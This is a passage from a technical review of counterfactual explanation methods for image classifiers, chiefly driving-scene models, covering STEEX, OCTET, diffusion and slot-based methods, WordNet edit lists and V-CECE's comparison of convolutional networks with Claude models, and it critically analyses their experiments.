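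The explanations were more useful taken together. When Baia and Cavallaro grouped them by topic, those for PrivacyAlert were mostly about nudity and intimate moments, while those for VISPR also covered documents, cars and smartphones. This difference would matter to someone choosing training data for a privacy classifier. Baia and Cavallaro did not test whether individual explanations help people.

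### Whether the word fits the shift

All these methods run the original classifier on the shifted numbers, so the change in output is real, but the word attached to the shift may not describe it accurately. Nicolson and colleagues show that a direction labelled "striped" may also represent "red", for instance if the two concepts occur together.

This can produce a false explanation. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with stripes and one that rises with redness. Most of the striped example images were also red, so the learned direction for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that a class's score equals the second activation. Each unit added along the "striped" direction raises this score by 0.6, so a large enough shift will change the label. The explanation will be "add stripes", although stripes have no effect on the score.

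Nicolson and colleagues found that such mixtures made the explanations of a skin lesion classifier uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of images without the concept substantially affected what a direction meant. They recommend checking how similar the directions for different concepts are, and learning each concept in several layers, because directions for the same concept in two layers can affect the output differently.

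They also found that a direction can depend on position, so it might represent stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes in general. This can be useful for the street photograph, where we would want a direction for "car on the right" and could try to learn it from examples with cars only on that side.

As with swapping regions, changing the activations may produce values that no real image could. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes parts of a network that stay inactive for real inputs but switch on after an artificial shift and change the output. The label then changes for a reason that never applies to photographs. The limits used by Abid and colleagues reduce this risk, but they apply to each concept separately, so a combination of permitted changes may still match no real image.

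How often this happens is unclear. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that shifts along concept directions generally stayed closer to real data than masking parts of the image did. But masked images are themselves unusual, so this is weak evidence that the shifts stay close to real data. *MANCE* (2026) proposes keeping each shift within the region that real inputs occupy, on the hypothesis that this disturbs other concepts less.

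A more direct check is to make the named change in the image and rerun the whole network, as methods that carry out a list of edits do. Abid and colleagues did something similar in reverse, starting with a known change to 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples, a green variety that the network had seen only in colour. As they gradually turned the photographs grey, the probability of "Granny Smith" fell and the weight for "greenness" rose. In this case "greenness" correctly named the change, because they had removed the green themselves.

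## Changing objects in driving scenes

One can test whether a car matters to a driving classifier by moving the car in the picture and running the classifier again. The hard part is redrawing the street. Jacob and colleagues trained DiVE, which can redraw small portraits, on street photographs, and its pictures came out almost uniformly grey.

### Many objects and several causes

A driving scene contains many objects, unlike a portrait, which has one subject roughly in the middle. The photographs in BDD-OIA are especially crowded because its creators picked scenes with more than five pedestrians or more than five vehicles, according to *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024). A traffic light only a few pixels wide can determine the classifier's decision, so a generative model has to draw small details correctly throughout the image.

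Driving decisions also tend to have several causes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a car waiting to turn left at an intersection with two other vehicles in its way. Removing only one vehicle changes nothing because the other still blocks the turn, so a test that removed one object at a time would rate both as irrelevant. The paper instead starts from an empty intersection, where the car can turn, and measures how adding a vehicle changes the planned path.

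*What Do They See?* (2026) explains newer driving models that output a path instead of yes-or-no labels. Its method cuts one object out of the camera image, fills the gap with generated background, runs the model again and measures how far the path shifts. It repeats this for every object and ranks them by the size of the shift. If two vehicles each block the way, removing one leaves the other in place, so both could rank near the bottom.

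A counterfactual search can change two vehicles at once, so it can find a joint cause. But the resulting picture doesn't show whether both changes were necessary.

### Restyling a whole class of objects

Jacob and colleagues' method, STEEX, was the first to produce usable counterfactuals for crowded street scenes. A segmentation network assigns every pixel of the query image to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then summarises the appearance of each class in a style code. A generative model $G$ redraws the street from the segmented layout $S$ and the codes, and the search changes only the codes:

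$$\min_{z} \; L(f(G(S, z)), y') + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{20} \lVert z_c - z_c^x \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ is the candidate code for class $c$, and $z_c^x$ is the code the encoder computed from the query image. Since $S$ stays fixed, every object keeps its place and outline.

In one example, the classifier's output was "stop". The search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car in front, and the output changed to "move forward". To find out whether both changes were necessary, Jacob and colleagues let the user choose which classes could change and kept the codes for all the others fixed. When only the traffic light could change, turning it green was enough to change the output, even though a stopped car still blocked the road. When only the buildings could change, green or red gleams on the façades changed some decisions.

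Jacob and colleagues also tested whether the changes reflect what a classifier uses, using portraits instead of street scenes. They trained three classifiers to predict youth from photographs with everything hidden except the top, middle or bottom. For each classifier, they then compared how far the search moved each style code with the average across all three.

| Part the classifier could see | Codes that changed most, relative to the other classifiers |
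|---|---|
| Top | Hat, hair, background |
| Middle | Nose, glasses, eyes |
| Bottom | Neck, necklace, clothes |

This is better evidence of faithfulness than a high success rate, because the experimenters knew which part of the picture each classifier could use. However, the test only shows that STEEX can distinguish between large areas of a face. For a street scene, we would want to know whether it picks out the right car.

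STEEX can't restyle one car alone, because all the cars in a picture share one style code. Zemni and colleagues observe that it tends to restyle every car when only one matters to the classifier. Its other main limitation is the fixed layout, which prevents the search from revealing that a car's position mattered. Jacob and colleagues left moving, adding and removing objects to future work.

### A street made of 40 blobs

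Zemni and colleagues, a team that includes most of the people who developed STEEX, addressed both limitations in OCTET. They replaced the segmented layout with BlobGAN, a generative model that composes a picture from "blobs". Each blob $k$ has two parts:

- $\phi_k$ holds five numbers for an ellipse: two for its centre, and one each for its size, aspect ratio and angle.
- $\psi_k$ is a style vector, a longer list of numbers that describes what the ellipse contains.

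BlobGAN first draws the ellipses on a canvas and fills them with their style vectors. Further layers turn the canvas into a picture that roughly follows this layout. If a blob's size falls to zero or below, BlobGAN leaves it out, so the search can add or remove an object by gradually changing one number.

BlobGAN's developers had used 10 blobs for pictures of rooms. Zemni and colleagues used 40 for streets and trained the model for 17 days on a single graphics processor. They gave it no information about the number, type or position of the objects. They trained it only to produce pictures that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs, yet most blobs came to represent a particular kind of object in a particular area, such as a car on the right.

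Before the search can begin, OCTET has to convert the query image $x$ into blobs. An encoder $E$ makes a first guess, and an optimiser then improves it:

$$\min_{\phi, \psi} \; \text{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x) + L_2(\hat{x}, x) + L_2\big(h(\hat{x}), h(x)\big) + L_2\big((\phi, \psi), E(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{x} = G(\phi, \psi)$ is the redrawn image, $L_2$ is the L2 distance and $h$ gives the activations of one of the classifier's inner layers. The LPIPS term and the pixel distance make the redrawn image look like the photograph. The activation term makes the classifier process the two images similarly, and the last term keeps the blobs close to the encoder's estimate.

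With all four terms, 91.3% of the redrawn images received the same decision as the photograph, compared with only 73.0% without the activation term. FID and LPIPS hardly differed between the two versions, so these measures must barely capture whatever preserves the decision. It could be a small visible detail such as a brake light, which would be welcome, or a pattern that people can't see. Removing the last term also left the average scores about the same, even though some objects disappeared from the pictures, especially grey cars that blend into the road.

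The whole procedure takes about 28 seconds per counterfactual, of which 85% goes on converting the photograph into blobs.

### Why most blobs stay where they are

With the street in blob form, OCTET solves

$$\min_{\phi, \psi} \; L(f(G(\phi, \psi)), y') + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{40} \Big( \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^x \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^x \rVert_1 \Big)$$

where $\phi_k^x$ and $\psi_k^x$ describe blob $k$ in the redrawn query image. The main difference from STEEX's distance, apart from the blobs themselves, is that OCTET adds up absolute changes instead of squared ones.

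A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose the score for "can turn right" has to rise by 6. Moving the car on the right raises it by 3 per unit of distance, and moving any of the other 39 blobs raises it by 0.5 per unit. The cheapest solutions are:

| Distance | Car on the right moves by | Each other blob moves by | Share of the rise due to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes (L1) | 2 | 0 | 100% |
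| Squared changes | 0.96 | 0.16 | 48% |

The L1 penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of movement, so for a fixed total penalty it is best to move only the most effective blob. The squared-distance penalty is almost zero for the first small movement of any blob, so every blob that helps at all moves a little. The resulting picture would show 40 slight changes, and a reader could easily miss that the car on the right is six times as influential as anything else. With L1, a number stays at its original value unless changing it would lower the loss by more than λ per unit.

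The distance used by Zemni and colleagues is the L1 distance over all the numbers in the code. They describe it as a sum of separate distances for each object, but grouping the numbers by blob doesn't change the total. Changing five numbers in one blob adds as much to the distance as changing one number in each of five blobs by the same amounts. The distance therefore favours changing few numbers rather than few objects. The result is readable mainly because a single number, such as the horizontal position of a blob, can move a whole car. To favour changing few objects directly, one could square and add the changes within each blob, take the square root, and then add up the 40 results.

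Zemni and colleagues think most of the small differences between a finished counterfactual and the original photograph come from converting the photograph into blobs. To check, they ran the search on street images that BlobGAN had generated, which need no conversion, and found that it changed little in them. A reader should therefore compare the counterfactual with the redrawn image, not with the original photograph.

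### Asking about one car

The search usually determines which objects to change, but a user can also select a particular one. OCTET then changes only the numbers for that object's blob and leaves the other 39 blobs unchanged. The user can also restrict the search to positions or to styles.

Since the blobs have no labels, the user first has to find the one for the object they want to change. Zemni and colleagues removed each blob from 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count how many car pixels disappeared. Six blobs were mostly cars. They then plotted where each blob's centre lay in 10,000 generated scenes, which showed that blob 30 was usually a car in the middle and blob 35 a car on the right. Resizing or moving these blobs by hand confirmed this. BlobGAN is trained without labelled images, but this way of finding cars relies on a segmentation network that needs them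 for training.

In one photograph, the car in front seemed to be braking, but the classifier did not output "stop". A search restricted to that car moved it closer and made its brake lights stand out more, and the output changed to "stop". Zemni and colleagues then let the search use car blobs that were not visible in the scene. The search added another vehicle with its brake lights on, which also produced "stop". They had not expected this result and suggest that it might be a reason to examine the classifier more closely.

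These searches show how changing a car could affect the decision, not how the car affected it in the original photograph. A search that can move any car right up to the windscreen will probably change the decision eventually. The result is more informative when the change is small, or when the user compares how much each of several objects would have to change.

### Success rates and realism

Zemni and colleagues compared OCTET with STEEX on a classifier of all four BDD-OIA labels, using several values of λ. For a fairer comparison, they also tested a version of OCTET that changes only styles. At the settings with the most successes, both versions of OCTET reached the target class in 98.9–100% of attempts for every label, and STEEX did so in 99.9–100%. Rates were lower at other settings, including one where STEEX succeeded in only 44.1% of attempts for "turn right".

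Both versions of OCTET had a lower FID than STEEX, so their pictures looked more like real photographs. But OCTET's redrawn query images were already more realistic before the search began, with an FID of 53.3 compared with 60.2 for STEEX's, so the advantage comes largely from the generative model. The style-only version also stayed closer to the original photograph than STEEX did. Zemni and colleagues attribute this to its ability to restyle one car instead of all of them.

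Newer methods based on diffusion models have achieved far better scores. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared their method with two older diffusion methods, DiME and ACE, and with the published results for STEEX. The classifier decided whether a car could move forward.

| Method | Success rate | FID | FID against different photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 | – |
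| DiME | 90.5% | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| ACE | 99.9% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 3.2 | 7.9 |

The low FID scores partly reflect how little these methods change the image. STEEX and OCTET redraw the whole street, whereas MaskDiME changes only the parts to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, about 10% of the pixels at each step. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unchanged areas can bias FID. The scores in the last column are based on comparing the counterfactuals with photographs other than their originals, which reduces this bias. On BDD-OIA, this correction raises MaskDiME's score from 5.4 to 23.4.

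The diffusion methods in this table change the colour of a traffic light more convincingly, but they have no separate code for each car, so a user can't use them to move only the car on the right. OCTET may still be more useful for that, even though its pictures are blurrier.

### Explaining which parts of the road are drivable

Self-driving systems often combine several networks, not all of them classifiers. Zemni and colleagues also applied OCTET to a segmentation model that labels each pixel as the car's own lane, a side lane it could drive in, or neither. The search works as before, except that the target is a whole map of labels and $L$ measures how much the model's map differs from that target. They made each target by adding or erasing part of a lane by hand in the model's own map.

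The counterfactuals changed road markings and the positions of vehicles. They indicated that the model treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line. When the target map excluded only a small part of a lane, the search placed a car there, and the model still marked the rest of the lane as drivable. These rules are sensible, so in this case the counterfactuals gave some reassurance about the model.

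### Testing OCTET on people

Zemni and colleagues tested whether the pictures help people understand a classifier. They trained a "turn right" classifier with a deliberate flaw. A car on either side of the road could affect its output, although only obstacles on the right should matter. They then randomly split 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning into two groups of 20.

All participants first saw 16 photographs with the classifier's output for each. One group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for every photograph, while the control group saw no explanations. Both groups then predicted the classifier's output for 12 new photographs without any help. Finally, they described in their own words what had guided their last prediction and any particular behaviour or problem they had noticed in the classifier.

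| Result | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| People who mentioned the left side | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0 of 20 |

Zemni and colleagues scored predictions against the classifier's output, as Akula and colleagues had, and chose the photographs so that knowing about traffic would not be enough to score well. In each set, half of the classifier's "yes" outputs and half of its "no" outputs were correct. Someone who judged every right turn perfectly but knew nothing about the classifier would therefore have scored 50%. The control group did barely better, so they seem to have learned almost nothing from seeing 16 photographs with their outputs.

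Because of the same choice, the 70% figure does not estimate how well people would predict the classifier in ordinary traffic. If the classifier is usually right there, people could do well just by assuming it is right.

On average, people who had seen counterfactuals predicted about 8.4 of the 12 outputs correctly, compared with 6.3 in the control group. Zemni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0028, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the groups were too small to measure the benefit precisely. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 29 percentage points for the difference between the groups. The researchers used five sets of photographs, which makes it less likely that a few unrepresentative ones produced the result.

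The result for the flaw is much clearer. If counterfactuals made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 0 would occur less than once in 50,000 experiments. But Zemni and colleagues counted a person as having found the flaw if their answers contained the word "left", and someone could write "left" without having noticed anything wrong.

The published answers suggest that this did not inflate the score. All 13 people mentioned cars on the left, and nearly all said that these cars made the classifier rule out a right turn. One asked whether the researchers had mirrored some training images without changing the labels, which could plausibly produce this flaw. The criterion may instead have missed some people. One participant who was not among the 13 wrote that the classifier looked for "a car within a radius", which fairly describes a model that reacts to cars on both sides.

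Seven of the 20 people who saw counterfactuals did not mention the left side. Zemni and colleagues take this as an argument against using a second network to test automatically whether counterfactuals reveal a bias. Even if the network detects the bias in the changed images, people may not notice it.

The study's main weakness is that its control group saw no explanations. The experiment therefore can't show whether moving objects helped more than STEEX's restyled cars or swapped regions would have. This matters because in Akula and colleagues' larger experiment, changed pixels and swapped regions also greatly improved people's predictions. Each counterfactual was also an extra picture with a known output, so the group given explanations saw 32 such pictures and the control group saw 16. Another group shown 16 more ordinary photographs would have shown how much of the benefit came from the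 extra examples.

The flaw also suited OCTET, because it concerned where the cars were, and OCTET can move and add cars. The study is good evidence that object-level edits can reveal flaws involving the position of objects, but people might not have found a flaw involving the weather or a pattern too faint to see.

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes a driving study in which people found object-level explanations more persuasive than pixel-level ones. Those explanations were not counterfactuals. The review also warns that they did not necessarily match the model's decisions, which matters because a wrong explanation could do more harm if people find it persuasive.

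### From blobs to slots

An ellipse describes a car roughly and a road even less accurately. Many newer models represent objects as "slots" instead, where each slot is a list of numbers. The slots compete for each part of the image, so if one takes up most of a car, little of it remains for the others. The model then has to rebuild the image from the slots alone. A blob has separate numbers for position, size and appearance, but a standard slot mixes them together. Changing a slot can therefore move an object and restyle it at the same time, and the user can't easily restrict the search to one or the other.

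*Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (ICML 2026) uses slots in a method called VOCCE. A diffusion model draws the picture from the slots, and the classifier steers each step of the drawing towards the target class. The classifier's gradient also changes the slots themselves, which allows edits to a single object or part.

If the search could change the slots freely, they might take values that correspond to no real object. VOCCE discourages this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the usual slot values as a set of overlapping clusters. The further a slot moves from all of these clusters, the higher the penalty. For a similar reason, Abid and colleagues limit how much of a concept their method may add, but unlike those limits, VOCCE's penalty accounts for how the numbers within a slot vary together.

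The experiments used ClevrTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured geometric shapes, and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. A further test transferred VOCCE from FFHQ, another set of portraits, to CelebA-HQ. The paper reports that VOCCE's changes were more local, closer to the query image and more realistic than those of leading earlier methods. In a user study, people preferred its edits, finding them more meaningful and subtle. These results are encouraging for scenes with separate objects, but a few geometric shapes are much simpler than a street full of traffic. The preference for VOCCE's edits also doesn't show whether people could predict the classifier better, which Zemni and colleagues measured.

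Slots don't always correspond to objects. Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, describe models of this kind in which slots become entangled or match the image's content poorly. If one slot contained both a car and the lane marking beside it, a search that changed this slot might alter both, and the reader could attribute the marking's effect to the car. Nguyen and colleagues add extra "register" slots to absorb attention that belongs to no object, and a training objective that ties each slot more closely to the image.

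Karnam and Sathish write in *EditCLEVR* that researchers have rarely tested directly whether changing one object changes only the model's code for that object. Their benchmark consists of pairs of simple computer-generated scenes with the same layout. In most pairs, one known object differs in one known property, such as its colour, and in the others nothing changes. A good model should change only the code of the altered object.

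Similar tests should be possible for street scenes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same four actions as BDD-OIA, and a program for generating more. An experimenter could move one car in such a scene and render it again with nothing else changed. Running the classifier on both images would show the true effect of the car's position. The experimenter could then compare this with the effect that OCTET or VOCCE suggests.

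## Choosing the shortest list of object edits

OCTET and VOCCE change a generative model's codes, so a person then has to look at the image and name what changed. Researchers at the National Technical University of Athens have developed a series of methods that instead describe each image as a collection of named objects. These methods insert, delete or replace objects in that collection, looking for the list of edits that reaches the target class with the smallest overall change. The early methods in the series do not generate images.

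### Pricing edits with a dictionary

*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) starts from images whose objects people have labelled. It links each label to WordNet, a dictionary database that places concepts under more general ones. It measures the replacement of one concept with another by the number of links on the shortest path between them. In its example, "cat" and "dog" sit under "mammal", "ant" sits under "insect", and both "mammal" and "insect" sit under "animal". Replacing a cat with a dog therefore counts as 2, and replacing it with an ant counts as 4.

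Deleting an object counts as replacing it with the top entry, and inserting one counts as the reverse. Deleting a cat therefore takes 3 steps, while inserting an unspecified animal takes 1. Users can lengthen individual links to discourage certain edits, such as those nobody could carry out in practice.

The distance between two images is the lowest total weight of any list of edits that turns one collection of objects into the other. To find it, a program first sets aside the objects that both images share. A standard matching algorithm then pairs each remaining object with an object in the other image, or with a deletion or insertion, so that the total weight is as low as possible.

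### A matching worked by hand

Suppose the query photograph contains a road, a car and a person, and the classifier labels it "stop". Another photograph, labelled "move", contains a road and a tree. The road is in both, so it drops out. Let us make up some prices: 9 for replacing the car with a tree, 7 for replacing the person with a tree, 6 for deleting the car, 5 for deleting the person and 4 for inserting a tree. There are three possible lists:

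| List of edits | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the car with a tree, delete the person | 9 + 5 | 14 |
| Replace the person with a tree, delete the car | 7 + 6 | 13 |
| Delete the car, delete the person, insert a tree | 6 + 5 + 4 | 15 |

The shortest list replaces the person with a tree. Most people would instead say that the car and the person are gone, and many would not mention the tree.

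The numbers assigned to the edits are invented, but their order is realistic. WordNet groups things by kind, so people and trees are both organisms, while a car is an artefact. For a driver, a person and a car have more in common, since either can be in the way. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Choose your Data Wisely*, the next paper in the series, concede that path length may not be the best measure of similarity.

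The way edits are measured also favors replacements. One path from "person" to "tree" goes up to the top entry and down again, and its length is the distance for deleting the person plus the distance for inserting the tree. The shortest path can't be longer than that, so a replacement never adds more to the total than a deletion and an insertion (here 7 against 9). Filandrianos and colleagues noticed that their explanations tended to keep the number of objects constant, and gave the same reason. Forbidding the replacement of people with trees would not help much in the example, because the remaining list with the smallest total distance turns the car into a tree.

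For these two photographs, the choice of list affects only the wording, since all three lists remove the car and the person and add a tree. But the edit distance also determines which photograph counts as the nearest. If a program then paints the edits, the pairing can determine where the tree goes, and a tree painted where the person stood might be in the middle of the road.

### Comparing two real photographs

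Filandrianos and colleagues give each step between two images a weight, which is the distance between the images divided by how much the classifier's output differs between them. They then look for the path with the smallest total weight from the query image to any image of the target class, and this path can pass through other images. The weighting seems meant to produce gradual transitions, but a step that is half as long and changes the output half as much has the same weight as the full step, so two such steps have twice the total weight. Dervakos and colleagues instead use the nearest image of the target class.

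For a photograph of one bedroom, the explanation was that adding a child would change the label to "playhouse". For another, it was that adding a cat would change the label to "veterinarian's office". Each explanation compares the photograph with a second one that the classifier gave the new label. The second photographs also showed bedrooms, so the classifier had mislabelled them, and the explanations seem to reveal a fault. But the photographs in each pair show different rooms, and they also differ in lighting, viewpoint and everything the annotators left out. Nobody ran the classifier on the original bedroom with a cat added, and Dervakos and colleagues admit that their method can't test edited images. Such a list of edits is a good hypothesis about the classifier, but somebody still has to check it.

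The evidence is stronger when many lists agree. Filandrianos and colleagues score each concept by how often the lists insert it minus how often they remove it, divided by the number of images. If two of three lists insert a concept and none removes it, the concept scores 2/3. For the target class "computer room", the lists often added people but never computers. The researchers first suspected a bug, then discovered that most images with this label showed people in laboratory-like rooms without computers.

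All these lists are based only on the classifier's outputs on real images. Two classifiers that gave identical outputs for a collection of bird photographs would therefore receive identical explanations, even if one relied on the beak and the other on the water behind the bird. Telling them apart requires photographs in which the usual beak appears without the usual water.

In one test with computer-generated shapes, for example, the large cube was always grey in the training images for one class. The classifier was 99% accurate on images with the same pattern, but on images with cubes of random colours it scored only 0.27 for that class, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Filandrianos and colleagues built their lists from the images with random colours, the most frequent insertions were "grey" and "grey large cube", which correctly identified the flaw. Lists built from the training images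 would have included "grey" for any accurate classifier, because every example of the class had a grey cube.

### What graphs add to sets

A set of concepts records which objects are in an image, but not how many there are or how they relate. Dervakos and colleagues partly solved this by attaching relations to the objects, so that an image becomes a set of small sets. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph, with a node for each object and a labelled link for each relation. It gives two examples of what sets miss. A photograph of one cyclist can have the same set of concepts as a photograph of dozens. And if a rider has no helmet on in the first photograph but wears one in the second, comparing sets may suggest no edit, whereas comparing graphs adds a "wearing" link between the rider and the helmet.

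The time needed to find the shortest list of edits that turns one graph into another can grow exponentially with the size of the graphs. Dimitriou and colleagues estimate the length of this list for about half of all pairs, roughly 70,000 for a collection of 500 images. They then train a network to map each graph to a point so that the distances between points match these estimates. For a new query, the program picks the image in the target class with the closest point and works out the edits only for that image.

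| Test | Graphs | Sets | Region swaps (Vandenhende and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per explanation, birds | 10.5 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| Edits, everyday scenes with many relations | 12.1 | 12.2 | – |
| Edits, random everyday scenes | 19.7 | 19.7 | – |

Graphs helped with the birds, where every part has its own colour and shape. For everyday scenes from the Visual Genome collection, the graph and set methods picked the same image in about three quarters of cases. The shortcut chose the same image as the slower graph comparison for only 19% of the birds and 21–25% of the everyday scenes.

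Thirty-three students compared the bird photographs that the methods chose. They preferred the graph method's choice to the set method's in 49% of comparisons, preferred the set method's in 19%, and were undecided in the rest. When the alternative was the method of Vandenhende and colleagues, they preferred the graph method's choice in 48% of comparisons and the alternative's in 26%. In a teaching experiment with the same students, those who saw photographs with graphs and edits later classified 93.9% of test photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% for those who saw only graphs and edits. Dimitriou and colleagues compare these results with the 82.1% that Vandenhende and colleagues reported.

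That comparison is unfair because the 82.1% came from different people and applied only to photographs selected to suit the method. The graphs came from annotators' records of each bird's parts. People's ability to recognise birds from such descriptions alone is impressive, but, as in the earlier bird experiments, it shows little about the classifier.

Dimitriou and colleagues did not repeat the teaching experiment with everyday scenes, because people already know a kitchen from a bedroom. They imagine a collection in which only the bedrooms have televisions, so the explanations repeatedly include the edit "add TV", and conclude that such explanations would be useless to people. That is true for someone learning about bedrooms, but an engineer would want to know that the classifier might rely on televisions.

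*U-CECE* (2026) combines concept sets, sets of sets and graphs in one framework, so users can choose the level of detail that suits their data and computing budget.

### Carrying out the list

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) finds the nearest real image of the target class and the shortest list of edits. Unlike the earlier methods, it then paints the edits into the query image one at a time and runs the classifier again after each. It stops when the label changes or the edits run out. It uses sets of objects, without relations between them.

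The program doesn't need the classifier's internal numbers, so it can explain models that outsiders can only query. Spanos and colleagues applied it to several versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of vision-language models, by asking them to label each image seven times and taking the most frequent answer.

Since the program may stop early, the order of the edits matters. Spanos and colleagues tried three ways of choosing it:

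- Local ordering shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet the current picture and the remaining edits, and asks for the most sensible next one.
- Global ordering ranks edits by how often they appear in the lists for the whole class, much like the concept scores of Filandrianos and colleagues, and applies the highest-ranked edit that is possible in the picture.
- Local–global ordering uses only the edits on the image's own list, but in the order of the global ranking.

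In the request for local ordering, Claude receives one list of objects to add and another of objects to remove, and is allowed to combine them into replacements. Claude could therefore ignore the pairing from the matching step and avoid replacing a person with a tree.

To delete a car, the program uses one model to find it by name and another to outline it, then slightly enlarges the outlined area. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts what is behind the car, such as the road, and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, repaints the area to match. For an insertion, Claude selects the object that the new one should appear in front of. Spanos and colleagues chose not to train the diffusion model on the driving photographs, because it might have learned the same spurious correlations as the classifiers and produced pictures that change the label too easily.

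They describe the full list as provably minimal and guaranteed to change the class. This holds only in the sense that applying every edit gives the object list of a real image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The guarantee doesn't cover the painted picture that people see, which still shows the original street and may get a different label from the real image. With local ordering, 11.1% of attempts on one network, DenseNet, did not change the label.

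### DenseNet and Claude on street scenes

The main experiment used street photographs from BDD100K, with the labels "stop" and "move". DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, the older standard design for image classifiers. Swin is a vision transformer. The Claude models date from March 2024 to February 2025. The ranges cover the three orderings.

| Classifier | Success rate | Average number of edits |
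|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.8–88.9% | 4.77–5.37 |
| ConvNeXt | 81.4–95.4% | 4.91–5.86 |
| EfficientNet | 87.8–98.1% | 3.76–4.10 |
| Swin | 82.6–94.1% | 4.71–5.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1–95.6% | 3.13–3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6–98.1% | 2.44–3.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.5–99.8% | 3.03–3.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning before it answers | 96.4–98.2% | 3.78–4.37 |

In one example, a car blocked the road and the label was "stop". The program removed the car first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer changed to "move". DenseNet's output changed only after six edits. By then, the pavement on the left and a building on the right had disappeared, and a halo had appeared. On the project page, Spanos and colleagues call this final picture an adversarial example.

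They then showed such sequences to 31 people, who marked the step at which they thought "stop" should become "move", or answered that it never should. The participants also judged whether the final picture was free of serious visual flaws. The column for random marking in the table below is not from the paper. It shows the average step marked by someone who picks at random, which is $(n+1)/2$ for a sequence of $n$ edits.

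| Classifier | Edits until its label changed | Edits until people would change it | Random marking | Pictures judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 3.11 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 4.18 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 3.48 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 3.66 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 1.96 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 81.2% |
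| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 1.75 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 2.67 | 70.0% |

The paper's main text gives 59.7% as the share of DenseNet's pictures that were visually incorrect, but the table gives it as the share that were correct. The table is right, because the appendix reports that people judged 64.58%, 57.89% and 56.67% of the pictures correct for the three orderings, which average 59.71%. Most of DenseNet's final pictures therefore looked acceptable, which weakens the main text's argument that DenseNet's label changes only once the picture no longer looks coherent.

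### Whether Claude shares human concepts and older networks do not

Spanos and colleagues conclude that vision-language models understand the scenes in a way compatible with how people do, while older networks do not. The slides for *V-CECE* attribute the older networks' decisions to statistical dependencies instead of meaning. This may be true, but the experiment supports it much less than the gap between 5.22 and 2.21 suggests.

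Each sequence ended where the classifier's label changed, so people could only agree with the classifier, mark an earlier step or decline to mark one. Longer sequences gave them more earlier steps to choose from. Even with random marking, the gap would be 2.1 edits for DenseNet and 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The actual gaps were 3.0 and 0.9, both about 1.4 times as large. For Claude 3 Haiku and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people's average was almost the same as with random marking. The averages show that Claude's sequences were shorter, but they are little evidence that people agreed more closely with Claude. A better design would show everyone the complete sequence of edits, whatever the classifier's response.

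The sample also seems to have favoured Claude. Compared with the full experiment, EfficientNet's sequences in the survey were longer, averaging 5.96 edits instead of about 4, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet were shorter. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was small and regard its results as early insights. They did not measure how much participants agreed with one another.

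Drawing errors also build up with each edit. If each edit had a 10% chance of leaving a visible flaw, about 58% of pictures would have no visible flaws after 5.22 edits, and 79% after 2.19. These figures are close to the 59.7% and 81.2% that people judged correct for DenseNet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ConvNeXt and EfficientNet did worse than this rule predicts, but for the other classifiers the number of edits could explain most of the difference in quality.

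Errors in the first edit may matter even more. When Stable Diffusion replaces a car with road, the repainted patch may have a texture that people overlook but that DenseNet treats as an obstacle. The patch would then keep the label at "stop", and further edits would add more such patches. A simple control would be to repaint an equally large piece of empty road in a photograph labelled "move". If DenseNet's output changed to "stop", the experiment would have measured sensitivity to repainting as well as the use of concepts. The effect of edit order gives some indication of this sensitivity. Local and local–global ordering start from the same list of objects, but ConvNeXt's success rate was 95.4% with local ordering and 82.1% with local–global ordering.

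Claude also had help that the older networks did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided what should appear behind deleted objects and where new ones should go, so one of the classifiers under test helped design the test pictures. The labeling prompt instructed the Claude models to judge whether the car had to stop or move "based on its surroundings" and to pay attention to the meaning of each class. This is close to the question the human participants answered. DenseNet could learn the task only from its training examples.

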